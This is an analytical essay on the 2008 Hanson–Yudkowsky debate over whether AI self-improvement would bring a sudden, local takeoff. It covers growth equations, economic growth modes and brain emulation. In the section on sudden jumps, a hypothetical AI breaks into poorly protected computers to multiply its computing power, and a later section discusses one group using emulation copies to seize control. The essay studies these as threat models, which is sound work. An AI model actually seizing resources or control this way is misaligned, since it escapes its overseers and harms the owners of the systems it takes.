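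On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite. They pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and after each earlier step the radiation rose and then leveled off. Before the last step, of twelve inches, Fermi told the team that the level would now keep climbing. He had calculated when this would happen, whereas someone who had looked only at the earlier readings would have expected the radiation to level off again. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The pile had reached a k, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, of 1.0006.

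Yudkowsky's 2013 report also explains how fast the reaction in Fermi's pile grew. With a k of 1.0006, the radiation took about 1,155 generations of neutrons to double. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, and these stretched the average generation to roughly a tenth of a second, so doubling took about two minutes. With the same k but no late neutrons, Yudkowsky noted, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. A k above 1 therefore means that growth will continue, but its speed also depends on the length of a generation.

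For an AI, a generation is the time it takes to find an improvement and put it to use. An AI might rewrite some code in minutes, but building a new chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky expected an AI to choose the quick improvements for as long as they lasted. In his example, an investment that multiplies the stake by 1.001 every hour is far better than one that multiplies it by 100 in a year, because with reinvestment the hourly gains compound to more than 6,000-fold over the year.

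In the same report he described three possible futures. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, and even millions of machines as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one would. If k is slightly above 1, growth resembles that of the world economy but gradually speeds up, a view he tentatively attributed to Hanson. If k is far above 1 and the generations are short, there is an explosion. He warned against taking the comparison with uranium too literally, because a pile repeats the same event, whereas an AI can make a given improvement to a line of code only once. An AI's k is therefore a rough average, and it can fall as the easy improvements run out.

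Yudkowsky discusses one real program, EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It worked with rules of thumb called heuristics. Some helped it design things, such as circuits or fleets for the war game Traveller. Others proposed new heuristics and could apply to any heuristic, including themselves. For example, EURISKO started with a heuristic to investigate extreme cases and derived one to investigate cases close to the extremes. It became champion at Traveller without having played a human before. According to Yudkowsky, it was more recursive than either humans or natural selection. But its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer useful new ones, and it stopped improving even though Lenat helped prune the heuristics.

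Yudkowsky argued that EURISKO stalled because it changed itself blindly or by simple rules, without insight into what made a heuristic good. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was ignoring Lenat's own theory of why the program had stalled. That theory, which Hanson found plausible, had led Lenat to Cyc, a long project to write down everyday knowledge in a form that computers could use. Yudkowsky answered only with a list of his earlier posts. If EURISKO needed insight, one theoretical advance could make a similar program take off, but if it needed a vast stock of knowledge, its successors might improve only as fast as they could collect it.

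EURISKO shows that the ability to modify itself is not enough for an AI to take off abruptly. Yudkowsky accepted this and argued that there is a threshold of ability above which the AI, rather than its programmers, does most of the work of improving it. In 2013 he said he was very uncertain where the threshold lies. His median guess was well above an improved compiler, but well below an AI that could do computer science like John von Neumann, only faster and with more things in mind at once. He pointed out that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so an AI might not need to match human researchers before it took off.

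### Five sources of sudden jumps

By 25 November Yudkowsky had a list of five reasons to expect a self-improving mind to progress in jumps. He called the list "somewhat ad hoc".

- *Cascades* occur when one development makes others possible, as farming led to writing.
- *Cycles* are loops regular enough to repeat, such as a chain reaction or the reinvestment of profits. A small change that takes k past 1 makes a large difference.
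- *Insight* is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems cheaper to solve, as calculus did for physics. Yudkowsky expected an AI to jump ahead when it learned to do the theory of AI.
- *Recursion* is the fold.
- *Magic* is his name for abilities that nobody foresaw. The Victorians could imagine gigantic engines and flying machines, but hardly nanotechnology.

Recursion is the only item on this list that was missing from the human past. Cascades, cycles, insights and surprises all occurred while the brain stayed the same, and growth still looked fairly smooth on a large scale. They are reasons to expect uneven growth, but without recursion they are not reasons to expect the future to differ from the past. Many insights together can also produce steady growth. Hanson thought that a few insights apply very widely and a great many apply narrowly, and Yudkowsky himself remarked that nobody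 can repeat Newton's step to get a calculus twice as powerful.

Magic is the weakest item as evidence. Yudkowsky reasoned that a mind smarter than his own would look for shortcuts and find some he could not imagine. That is a fair reason to be unsure how far an AI could go, but the argument would be just as persuasive if no such shortcuts existed. Yudkowsky acknowledged this problem in 2013 and said he did not know how to argue about it properly.

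In December he added two more sources. One was that successive improvements vary in difficulty. The other was a *resource overhang*, a large supply of something useful that becomes available all at once. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that needs another fifty years to carry out the changes it has in mind. It then breaks into poorly protected computers across the internet, or finds a profitable way to rent many more, and has ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years shrink to five. Every later improvement to its code also runs on far more hardware, which raises k as extra uranium does in a pile. Those later improvements would have to provide the rest of the speedup, from five years to weeks.

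### The keyhole

The fourth premise remains, and it carries most of the weight. Yudkowsky wrote that a folded process "should either flatline or blow up", and that only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would steer it through the "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole". A simple family of equations is enough to test this:

dy/dt = y^a

Here the exponent a measures how strongly past progress adds to the speed of further progress. The table starts every curve at 1.

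| a | Type of growth | Time to reach 2 | Time to reach 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1 | 1,023 |
| 0.5 | With the square of time | 0.83 | 62 |
| 0.9 | With the tenth power of time | 0.72 | 10 |
| 1 | Exponential | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 1.1 | Explosive, infinite at time 10 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 2 | Explosive, infinite at time 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 |

If the keyhole means exactly exponential growth, it is as narrow as possible, because only a = 1 fits. But a wide range of other curves, those with a between 0 and 1, also neither flatline nor blow up. They grow without limit while their percentage growth rate falls. Curves with a just below 1 and just above 1 also stay fairly similar for a long time. A thousandfold increase takes 10 units of time when a = 0.9 and 5 when a = 1.1. The fourth premise is therefore false for this family as a claim about the shape of the curve.

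"Flatline or FOOM" is more plausible as a claim about human timescales. The equation doesn't specify whether a unit of time is a second or a century. With an exponent of 0.9, the thousandfold increase takes ten years if the unit is a year, and ten seconds if it is a second. Yudkowsky gave this reading in a reply to a reader, which the wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* collects with similar remarks. He wrote that "flatline or FOOM" only means that an AI will not hit "the human timescale keyhole", so it will be either so slow that it seems stuck to humans or so fast that it seems to explode. He compared this to how people think of livable temperatures as normal, although most of the universe is much colder or much hotter.

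The page also quotes Yudkowsky on AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He thought a close match unlikely, because an AI passes quickly through the small range where it is about as good as the best humans. AlphaGo won four games to one. That fits his point that a program may stay near the human level at one game only briefly, but human engineers were improving AlphaGo, so the match is no evidence about what the fold does. The page also presents an opposing view, tentatively attributed to the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris, among others, that mathematical models usually produce a soft takeoff.

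The comparison with temperature treats an AI's speed as a random draw from a vast range. There is reason to doubt this, because human researchers bring the AI to the point where its own work begins to matter. When it contributes as much as they do, the total effort has only doubled. If progress is proportional to effort, it is then about twice as fast as before, which is still a human timescale. The AI's share might go on to grow extremely quickly, but the feedback loop does not guarantee that, so a steep curve, a resource overhang or a sudden insight would have to explain it.

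Yudkowsky also made a mistake in the other half of the dichotomy. In a comment to Hanson under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he said that with sublinear returns, where each further unit of work adds less than the one before, the folded version of a process is slower than the original. His own equations usually give the opposite result. For example, y = t^0.5 reaches 10 after 100 units of time. Folding it gives dy/dt = y^0.5, so y grows roughly as t²/4 and reaches 2,500 in the same time. Some of that difference arises because folding turns a total into a rate. On the stricter reading, in which y is work and ability is its square root, ability grows as t/2 and reaches 50, which is still five times the original.

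Logarithmic returns, another of his examples, come closer to what he meant. On the stricter reading, the fold raises ability after a million units of time from about 13.8 to about 16.6, so the feedback helps only slightly.

Weakness can slow the folded version down, because the fold replaces an outside optimizer with the system itself. A system that does less work per year than the optimizer it replaces will fall behind at first. In the square-root example, the folded version trails until time 4. Yudkowsky made the same point about a newly built AI, which he compared to a baby that would stop improving almost at once without its programmers. This is a good reason to expect weak AIs to contribute little to their own progress, but it does not show that a stronger AI with diminishing returns would stall.

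Yudkowsky allowed two "small conceivable loopholes" in his argument. The first, which he thought absurd, is that every curve might change just after the part people have observed, in exactly the way needed for a moderate outcome. The second is that deliberate design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had met accelerating ones. This is more serious, because an engineer, unlike evolution, can look for the best improvements first and may well use them up. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky described the difficulty curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers as "almost certainly different" and left the relation between them as a question to work out. That makes it harder to rule out the second loophole by pointing to the evolutionary record.

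The history of chips supports Yudkowsky's argument better. The chip researchers in his example did a constant amount of work per doubling, whereas the real industry kept spending more. Yudkowsky noted that Intel's spending on research and factories had grown exponentially, but more slowly than computing power had. If that reflects the underlying difficulty, computing power grows more than proportionally with total work, so a in the equation above is greater than 1 and the fold still produces an explosion. How soon it comes depends on how far a exceeds 1 and how long the pattern lasts.

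By 2013 Yudkowsky was describing the alternatives as "bottleneck or breakthrough". He now allowed for a border between them, where minds make slow, steady and significant progress in improving themselves. He wrote that this border need not be wide, and that any mind within it would be moving toward the explosive side. That is correct if the exponent is above 1, but with an exponent below 1 such a mind keeps improving and never explodes.

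### What he was willing to predict

Speed alone would not make the takeoff local, so Yudkowsky also argued that improvements would stay inside the AI that made them. Two AIs with different designs would store what they learned in incompatible ways, and a change to one's code would be no use to the other. In 2008 hardly anyone bought ready-made mental contents for an AI program, which he took as a sign that such trade is difficult. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and later converge on shared standards.

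In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the rapid progress of open-source chess programs, together with Hanson's argument, had made a takeoff shared among many AIs seem "not completely unthinkable". He still expected a local takeoff, mostly because he expected very high returns. If a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, a rival would be unlikely to make the same discovery in that time. His argument for a local takeoff therefore depends largely on his argument that it would be fast.

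Yudkowsky also said that, if he was right, an AI should not improve itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Programmers should not be able to push an AI that hardly modifies itself up to human level and somewhat beyond, and see it keep improving smoothly with no explosion. A large population of specialized AIs should not grow together along an ordinary exponential curve with a shorter doubling time, which was how he understood Hanson's view. He allowed that programmers might push an AI smoothly as far as average human ability, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree.

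Yudkowsky made no numerical forecast. In the June essay he called the comparison "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. In December he wrote that he did not think anyone could solve equations describing a real self-improving AI, because jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls would upset any calculation and self-improvement would magnify their effects. A reader asked whether he should then just say that he didn't know what would happen. Yudkowsky answered that predicting an asteroid's exact path is a different problem from estimating the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth. The reply is sound in principle, but astronomers can calculate the size of that region, and he had no comparable calculation for the "keyhole", the narrow range of conditions that would produce a gradual takeoff.

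In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed that each side of the debate write down the growth curves it considered possible, rule out those that conflict with the historical record, and see what the rest implied about AI. He believed that the record already eliminated most regular curves that do not end in an explosion. But he thought the most likely answer from the first attempts at a formal model was "Dunno".

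## Hanson's history: a series of economic growth modes

In his reply to Yudkowsky's June essay, Hanson described his history as a story of "realized capability", and he took almost no position on which inventions caused the changes. He wanted to know how fast population and resource use grew, when the growth rate jumped, and by how much. He used the answers to predict the next jump.

### Measuring two million years of growth

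For most of history, population is a reasonable measure of what people could do. They lived near subsistence, so better ways of getting food increased their numbers but hardly raised their incomes. But in the last century or two, wealth has grown faster than population. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) therefore used world product, the market value of everything people produce. The economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it back to one million BC by combining modern figures with older population estimates. Hanson expressed it as the number of people it could support at subsistence level.

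Hanson replaced the oldest part of De Long's series, which came from forty-year-old speculation by a single author. His new figures, based partly on genetic evidence, put the population at about 10,000 in two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Of the 54 points in the series, only these two fall before 10,000 BC. The steady growth of the hunting era is therefore largely an assumption, and the researchers who supplied the evidence said only that they could not reject exponential growth.

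Hanson used brain size for the time before humans. Since animals became common in the fossil record, the mass of the largest animal had doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size had doubled about every 50 million. Together, these mean the largest brains doubled every 34 million years. Hanson acknowledged that brain size is not a form of world product. He included it because an economy like ours could not arise until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain.

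### Fitting the curve

Growth has sped up too much for a single exponential curve to fit this record. Hanson first tried a sum of four exponentials. Each one starts out tiny beside the one before it, grows faster and eventually makes up most of the total. The sum fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. The sum has more adjustable parameters, so a closer fit was likely. Economists still dispute whether growth came in steps at all. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls Hanson's paper the main attempt the post's author knows of to explore the idea of growth modes.

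One of the four terms was hard to interpret. It had a doubling time of 58 years and came between farming, at 860 years, and industry, at 15. Hanson thought it was there only because simple addition makes the change from one mode to the next too abrupt. He therefore tried another way of combining an old mode x with a new mode y:

total = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. If a is large, the total follows whichever mode is larger, so the growth rate changes suddenly when y overtakes x. If a is close to 0, the change is gradual. Three exponentials combined this way had an average error of 1.7 percent, and Hanson preferred this version. The table gives this version's results from the May 2000 revision of the paper, with speedups calculated from the doubling times.

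| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speedup over the mode before | Doublings in the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | more than 9.2 |

The speedups are surprisingly similar, considering that the doubling times range from millions of years to a few years. The transitions differ more in how sudden they were. The parameter a, which is higher for sharper transitions, was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson explained the sharp change to farming by competition, since farmers and hunters needed the same land and labor. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied better tools to farms, so the two grew together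 and the change to industry was slow.

On this fit, the transition to industry was so slow that industry would not overtake the older mode until 2020. Hanson saw the 15-year doubling time of his own day as a stage on the way to 6.3 years. He still held this view in 2004, writing in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. But if the fit is right, the doubling time should have fallen from about 19 years in 1950 to about 14 in 2003. Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, describes growth over that period as relatively steady, with little sign of a recent acceleration. The six-year figure is therefore doubtful, and the forecast partly depends on it.

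Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data from before 1900 and using them to predict how much the world economy would grow in the twentieth century. It grew 37-fold. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, while the version he preferred predicted 22-fold because it placed the industrial transition around 2060. Both tests cover growth within a transition that had already begun, so neither shows that the model could have predicted farming or industry in advance.

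Hanson also had to explain why an economy capable of faster growth had not grown that fast before. Some parts of an economy always grow much faster than the whole, but nearly all of them slow down once the size of the rest limits them. He suggested that, very rarely, a fast-growing part changes the rest so thoroughly that the whole economy begins to grow at its pace. Such a part may need an economy of a certain size or density before it can start. Scientific journals are a possible example. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. Hanson took this as weak evidence that networks of specialists who exchange knowledge drive the industrial mode.

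In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson compared the scheme with prehistory. Many archaeologists had believed in a revolution in human behavior about 50,000 years ago, which his list does not include. His model implied that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago. He cited new finds as support, including evidence that hunters in South Africa made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought. Such finds count against a sudden revolution, but they do not measure growth, and they fit a continuous acceleration as well as they fit his model. The post also treats the farming and industrial transitions as similarly smooth, although the earlier fit had made the farming transition much sharper than the industrial one.

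### A doubling every week to month

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that its speedup would resemble the previous ones. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speedups in the table gives doubling times of about 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The estimate relies on only three ratios, the first of which compares the growth of brains with the growth of a population. The simple sum of exponentials gave a much wider range, from about 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an early message to a mailing list, had given a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of his paper's final version, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

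By 2008 he was forecasting a doubling time of a week to a month. In the IEEE Spectrum article he derives this from the two most recent speedups, which he puts at about 60 and 250 times, and from an economy that doubles every 15 years. Those numbers give three weeks to three months. He could get a week to a month only by starting from the doubtful six-year doubling time, which gives about 9 to 38 days. Either way, the economy would grow more in a few years than it had in all of history.

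The date of the next transition is less certain than the rate. According to the article, the economy doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so another transition seemed overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next transition comes around 2075. That date also assumes growth is still speeding up. With a constant doubling time of 15 years, the six remaining doublings would last until nearly 2100.

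Hanson also worked out what people might notice as a new growth mode began. In one illustration, the new mode has a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and arrives as gradually as industry did. In 2041 it raises the world's annual growth rate by only 6 percent, for example from 4 percent to 4.24 percent. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. He thought physical limits would probably end such growth within a few decades at most.

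Only a few inventions could have such an effect. In rich countries about two-thirds of income goes directly to wages, so Hanson looked for something that could replace human labor. Even advanced nanotechnology seemed too narrow to him, since it would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of the American economy. Machines that could do most mental work as well as people would affect the whole economy.

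He pictured all the tasks in the economy as a landscape and the abilities of machines as a rising sea. Each rise floods some human jobs and makes the remaining ones more valuable, which is why machines had mostly raised wages. But if many jobs lie at about the same height, a small further rise would flood them all. Growth would then speed up for three reasons:

- A factory can make machine workers faster than people can raise and educate children.
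- The cost of those workers falls with the price of computing, which has long dropped faster than the economy has grown.
- Faster growth puts more computers to use and pays for more research on them, so they improve faster.

The third reason is a feedback loop, but Hanson said his forecast did not depend on how fast the machines became more intelligent. Machines that stayed at human level would be enough. Yudkowsky's argument, by contrast, requires an AI to become better at improving itself.

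The mechanism does not obviously produce growth as fast as the extrapolated rate. Hanson wrote in a 1998 paper that formal models of machine labor gave doubling times of "a year or so, or even much less". A reader's comment under *Testing My Growth Model* quotes one of Hanson's results, in which machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3 to 45 percent a year and the economy doubles every 18 months. That is about eighteen times slower than a doubling every month.

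### Whether the next jump belongs in the series

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was predicting the same growth rate, a doubling every month, for very different inventions. If the next big innovation were a series of drugs that each raised IQ by five points, Yudkowsky could believe that the economy would then double every seven years. For an AI that rewrites itself, he thought a month was far too slow.

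Hanson answered that his estimate was "unconditional", an average over everything the next innovation might be. He did not claim that all of these possible innovations would lead to the same rate, and he added that neither of them had said the next one would be a full artificial general intelligence. This removes the inconsistency but weakens the forecast as an argument against Yudkowsky, because an average of one month is compatible with a much faster takeoff from a self-improving AI. Hanson needed other arguments to rule that out, especially since he gave odds of a quarter to a half that the series would break off.

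Three days before Yudkowsky's June essay, Hanson published the post "Outside View of the Singularity". Taking an *outside view* means predicting a case from the record of similar cases and ignoring most of its details. People often predict more accurately this way, because the details make them overconfident. Hanson warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception.

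Yudkowsky's reply, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, points out that the evidence for outside views comes from predictions such as when students will finish their homework. Psychologists can compare hundreds of similar cases of this kind, whereas Hanson had only four transitions, which differed greatly from each other. Yudkowsky would have grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life and the origin of human design, and drawn the opposite lesson. He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's examples with its own.

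He also thought Hanson was extrapolating past the point where human brains, which had driven earlier growth, would themselves change or be replaced. If engineers thought a million times faster, progress should speed up whatever the earlier trend had been. Hanson could accept this, since he expected fast machine minds to speed up growth, but he disputed that such a change made the earlier transitions useless as a guide.

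Hanson replied that he had given many arguments besides the extrapolation, and that every prediction leaves out some details. He said the features that matter depend on the purpose. A hammer's length and weight matter for predicting how hard it hits, while its color and texture matter to a decorator. A hammer and a mask may therefore be alike for a decorator and completely different for a carpenter. Hanson described a self-improving AI as a system that grows mainly by gaining knowledge, and said that thousands of economic growth researchers had spent decades testing ideas about such systems. Yudkowsky had devised his own concepts, Hanson said, and they had not been tested in that way.

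This is a good reason to use economics to study growth within an era. It offers less support for Hanson's series of modes, because he knew of no one who had formally modeled long-run history that way before. His claim that the jumps between eras resemble one another was also new, and it rested on very few cases.

### Leaks and the size of the leader's gain

Growth rates alone cannot show who will benefit. Hanson compared the winners of past transitions and found that their advantage over rivals had shrunk with time. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals. Humans displaced their close relatives. The first farmers and the first industrial nations gained much smaller leads over their neighbors.

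Hanson attributed the difference mainly to how easily innovations leaked. A useful gene could not normally pass from early humans to chimpanzees, so it spread only as humans multiplied. A neighbor could learn to farm by watching a farmer, and a foreign firm could copy a machine or hire someone who understood it. Different languages and incompatible standards slowed this copying but did not stop it. Hanson expected information about machine intelligence to leak too, so the leaders would gain a lot but would not take over the world.

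The comparison fits the four cases, but so do other explanations. The early winners also had far longer to use their advantage, and life began without any competitors that could have copied it. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of leaks from the effects of these differences. The argument is more convincing as an account of how human projects work, because there are many examples of firms and countries copying one another.

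Hanson's favorite example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood where computers were going long before most people, yet his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that building powerful tools takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought a better mouse was nothing like a better brain, and one failure does not prove that a team can't gain a lead by improving its own tools.

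### The emulation scenario

On 22 November 2008 Hanson applied the argument to brain emulation, the route to machine intelligence he understood best. A working emulation has little direct value until it costs less to run than a human worker's wages, when it could be worth trillions of dollars to whoever controls it. Hanson thought few investors would risk a trillion dollars on a 1 percent chance of success, but that dozens of groups would try once an attempt cost less than a billion.

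Most of these projects would fail within ten years, and the others would learn from their mistakes. Eventually one would produce a sane and cooperative emulation. News of its success would attract huge investments to its competitors. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

The leader would then have to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson expected the first large savings to come easily and the later ones to require many small improvements. Once the emulation cost less than the wages of some profession, the leader would find it nearly impossible to resist selling it, even if sales made leaks more likely. Regulators might take months or years to approve it, and customers would need time to reorganize their work. A rival might be the first to sell emulations or to make them really cheap. The most successful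 country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. The whole economy would settle into a faster growth rate.

Carl Shulman accepted that emulation would come first but argued that it could still lead to one group taking control. The first project could scan a few skilled people with the same aims and run millions of copies of them. The copies could do research very quickly, and the project could restore them from saved versions before their values drifted apart. A government could use such copies to run its weapons and watch its population. Shulman added that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months, which might be long enough for one group to take control.

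Hanson replied that a business would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that even twins quarrel. He said he had claimed only that human projects leak much more than early humans leaked to chimpanzees, not that nobody keeps secrets. Shulman did not believe that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the technology to a private firm. Hanson admitted that an economically powerful Stalin might run such a project. Hanson's scenario therefore depends on markets and fairly open competition, which the history of innovation alone cannot guarantee.

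Faster growth also makes a lead of the same length a larger advantage. If an economy doubles every 15 years, a one-year lead makes it about 5 percent larger than a rival on the same path. The same lead makes a project whose output doubles every month about 4,000 times as large as its rival. Information would have to leak faster as growth sped up to keep the leader's advantage as small as it was in the Industrial Revolution. Hanson wrote that information "should remain leaky enough", but this is the step in his argument that most needs support.

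### The cortical algorithm and Hanson's answer

Yudkowsky's main reply was that humans could not copy the improvements that mattered. He expected an intelligence explosion to consist mostly of better mental software, with some help from better hardware. People cannot install an improved algorithm for the cerebral cortex in their heads the way they can buy a computer mouse and start using it. Even if AIs traded such improvements among themselves, which he thought unlikely, humans would be left out.

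Hanson answered that this did not explain why *other AIs* would be left out. He asked why one AI's discovery would not soon spread to the rest in a society with several AIs and perhaps emulations, and why an unfriendly AI would not use its discoveries to trade instead of going to war. He thought this was the key point and that Yudkowsky had still not argued for it clearly.

Yudkowsky gave a good reason why humans might fall behind machines, much as chimpanzees fell behind humans, but Hanson was right that this does not show that one machine would outrun all the others. On that question, Yudkowsky separately argued that AIs of different designs could not use each other's improvements. The strength of this argument depends on how similar the leading systems are and how quickly their methods spread.

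### Hanson's later statements

Hanson continued to link the size of a leader's gain to the size of individual innovations. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few large pieces. He argues that most innovation consists of many small steps, and that research is not lumpy in any academic field when measured by how often papers are cited. He therefore thought AI was unlikely to arrive without much warning. He also put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. AI has since advanced much faster than that estimate suggested, but fast progress can still consist of many small steps.

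In the spring of 2023 Hanson argued his case again in a series of interviews. His list, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, includes a podcast episode called "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong" and recorded discussions with several people concerned about AI risk. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an interview with the writer Richard Hanania, Hanson describes a pattern in which a small group adopts a view that seems unlikely on broad grounds and then develops many detailed arguments for it. Outsiders mostly discuss whether the basic idea is plausible and pay much less attention to the details. This is close to his 2008 warning about inside views. It gives outsiders a reason for caution, but they can't use it to judge whether the detailed arguments are wrong.

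*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether past economic eras can tell us anything about a sudden catastrophe. A nuclear explosion that wrecked the world economy would change it within minutes, far faster than any earlier transition, but this break from the historical trend would be no reason to think the bomb harmless. The comparison is inexact because a bomb only has to destroy things, while the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario also has to grow. Still, an AI might do enormous damage well before it made up a large part of the economy, and Hanson's growth curves cannot be used to estimate how likely that is.

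## Whether changes in optimization match the times when history sped up

In his reply of 23 June 2008, Hanson tested Yudkowsky's history against records of past growth. He reasoned that if changes to the process of optimization matter most, growth should have sped up most sharply when those changes occurred, but he found little sign that it had. Yudkowsky answered that he had never made this prediction, and the two then argued about how far anyone should trust a theory about the future that predicts so little about the past.

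### The ranking Hanson tested

In the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson sorted innovations by how much they should raise the growth rate of capability on Yudkowsky's view:

- The largest increases should come from a new dominant optimizer, such as natural selection, human brains with culture, or a full artificial general intelligence.
- Changes to an optimizer's structure should have a much smaller effect. In biology these were cells and sex, and in human history writing and science.
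- Object-level inventions that open the way to others should matter least.

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky gave no theoretical argument for this order, but thought that history could at least test it.

Hanson began with the fossil record. His source listed five dramatic events: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), bacteria in filaments (3.5 billion), single cells with a nucleus (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction among such cells (1.1 billion), and many-celled animals (0.6 billion). Perhaps two of the five changed the structure of natural selection, and none introduced a new dominant optimizer. The beginning of human culture is far less noticeable in the fossil record than any of them. Hanson admitted that the record is poor, and concluded only that it did not strongly support the ranking.

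Even this conclusion is too strong. Hanson's own series of growth modes includes the arrival of humans, so a list of events that omits it is a bad guide to the size of accelerations. The list also could not have shown a jump at the start of natural selection, because there are no older fossils to compare with the first ones.

Hanson's work on another question weakens the fossil test further. *Life Without Hard Steps?* argues that the great steps in evolution are spread roughly evenly over Earth's history, and that this would be a remarkable coincidence unless several of them were very unlikely to happen in the time available. Suppose that each step would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where every step succeeded in time, the gaps between steps are equal on average, however much the steps differ in difficulty. This would still hold if sex had made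 evolution ten times faster, provided the remaining steps were still very unlikely. So if Hanson is right about the hard steps, their dates provide almost no evidence about whether sex sped evolution up.

Hanson thought the more recent evidence was better. Growth sped up by similar factors with humans, farming and industry, whereas Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that the jump with humans was much larger than the other two. But the figure for humans is the least reliable, because it compares the growth of brains with the growth of a population. Farming and industry are easier to compare, but their similarity doesn't count against Yudkowsky's ranking, because both jumps would belong in the same class if writing had caused one and science the other, as Hanson took him to believe.

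Hanson therefore also had to dispute what caused the speedups. He pointed out that few people could write and that their writing did little to help farmers. He thought farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without being especially useful, so he attributed industry to networks of specialists instead. He concluded that an AI could likewise be fully able to rewrite itself but lack the wisdom to do so usefully.

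### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky gave Hanson credit for trying the test, but objected that population and output are poor measures of optimization. He imagined a new kind of wolf that uses 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better. It replaces the old kind, but the supply of prey does not grow. If the new wolves eat the same total amount as the old ones, their population will be about 9 percent smaller, even though selection has produced a better hunter.

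He gave a similar example from business. He recalled that Warren Buffett or Charlie Munger disliked technical improvements in some industries, because a machine that cut costs by 30 percent brought the owners little profit. Their competitors bought it too, and the customers got the savings.

Biologists had struggled with the same problem. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George Williams questioned the common belief that evolution progresses steadily towards more complex organisms. An amphibian's genes have to build both a tadpole and an adult, so it is unclear that a mammal is more advanced. The supposedly simple liver fluke takes several forms as it passes from water to snail to grass to sheep. Williams also noted that fishery biologists feared ancient kinds of fish, such as the bowfin and the lamprey, because they competed so well with newer ones.

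Yudkowsky preferred to measure how quickly new adaptations spread, but he did not know what faster adaptation would look like in the fossil record. Sex might produce more species by speeding up evolution, or fewer by mixing a population's genes and keeping it from splitting.

He also repeated that changes to the meta level are rare, so most accelerations must have other causes. Hanson had mostly tested whether a change to the optimizer was responsible whenever progress became much faster. Yudkowsky needed only the converse, that a change to the optimizer makes progress faster.

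But Yudkowsky had made a stronger claim in his June essay than his replies suggested. He wrote that a few changes, "like sex or science", occasionally affect the meta level, and that history then enters a new epoch in which "everything proceeds faster from there". Hanson quoted this passage and asked why anyone should worry that a future change of this kind would cause a speedup if past speedups had no connection with such changes.

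Yudkowsky's best answer, given in November, was that his argument concerned what would happen once recursion was added. By his own account, strong recursion had never occurred before. This means that Hanson's test can't refute the argument, but also that no past epoch can directly support it. Sex and science are evidence only that improving an optimizer has brought gains before, on a much smaller scale.

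A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, a later discussion page on the forum LessWrong, offered Yudkowsky another defense. The commenter argued that deeper changes take longer to affect results. Suppose that knowledge grows by one unit a year, and that an invention makes this yearly gain rise by 0.01 units every year. After ten years, the invention has added only half a unit to the ten that people would have gained without it. After a hundred years, it has added 50 units to the 100. A historian looking for a sudden jump at the time of the invention would miss the invention's effect.

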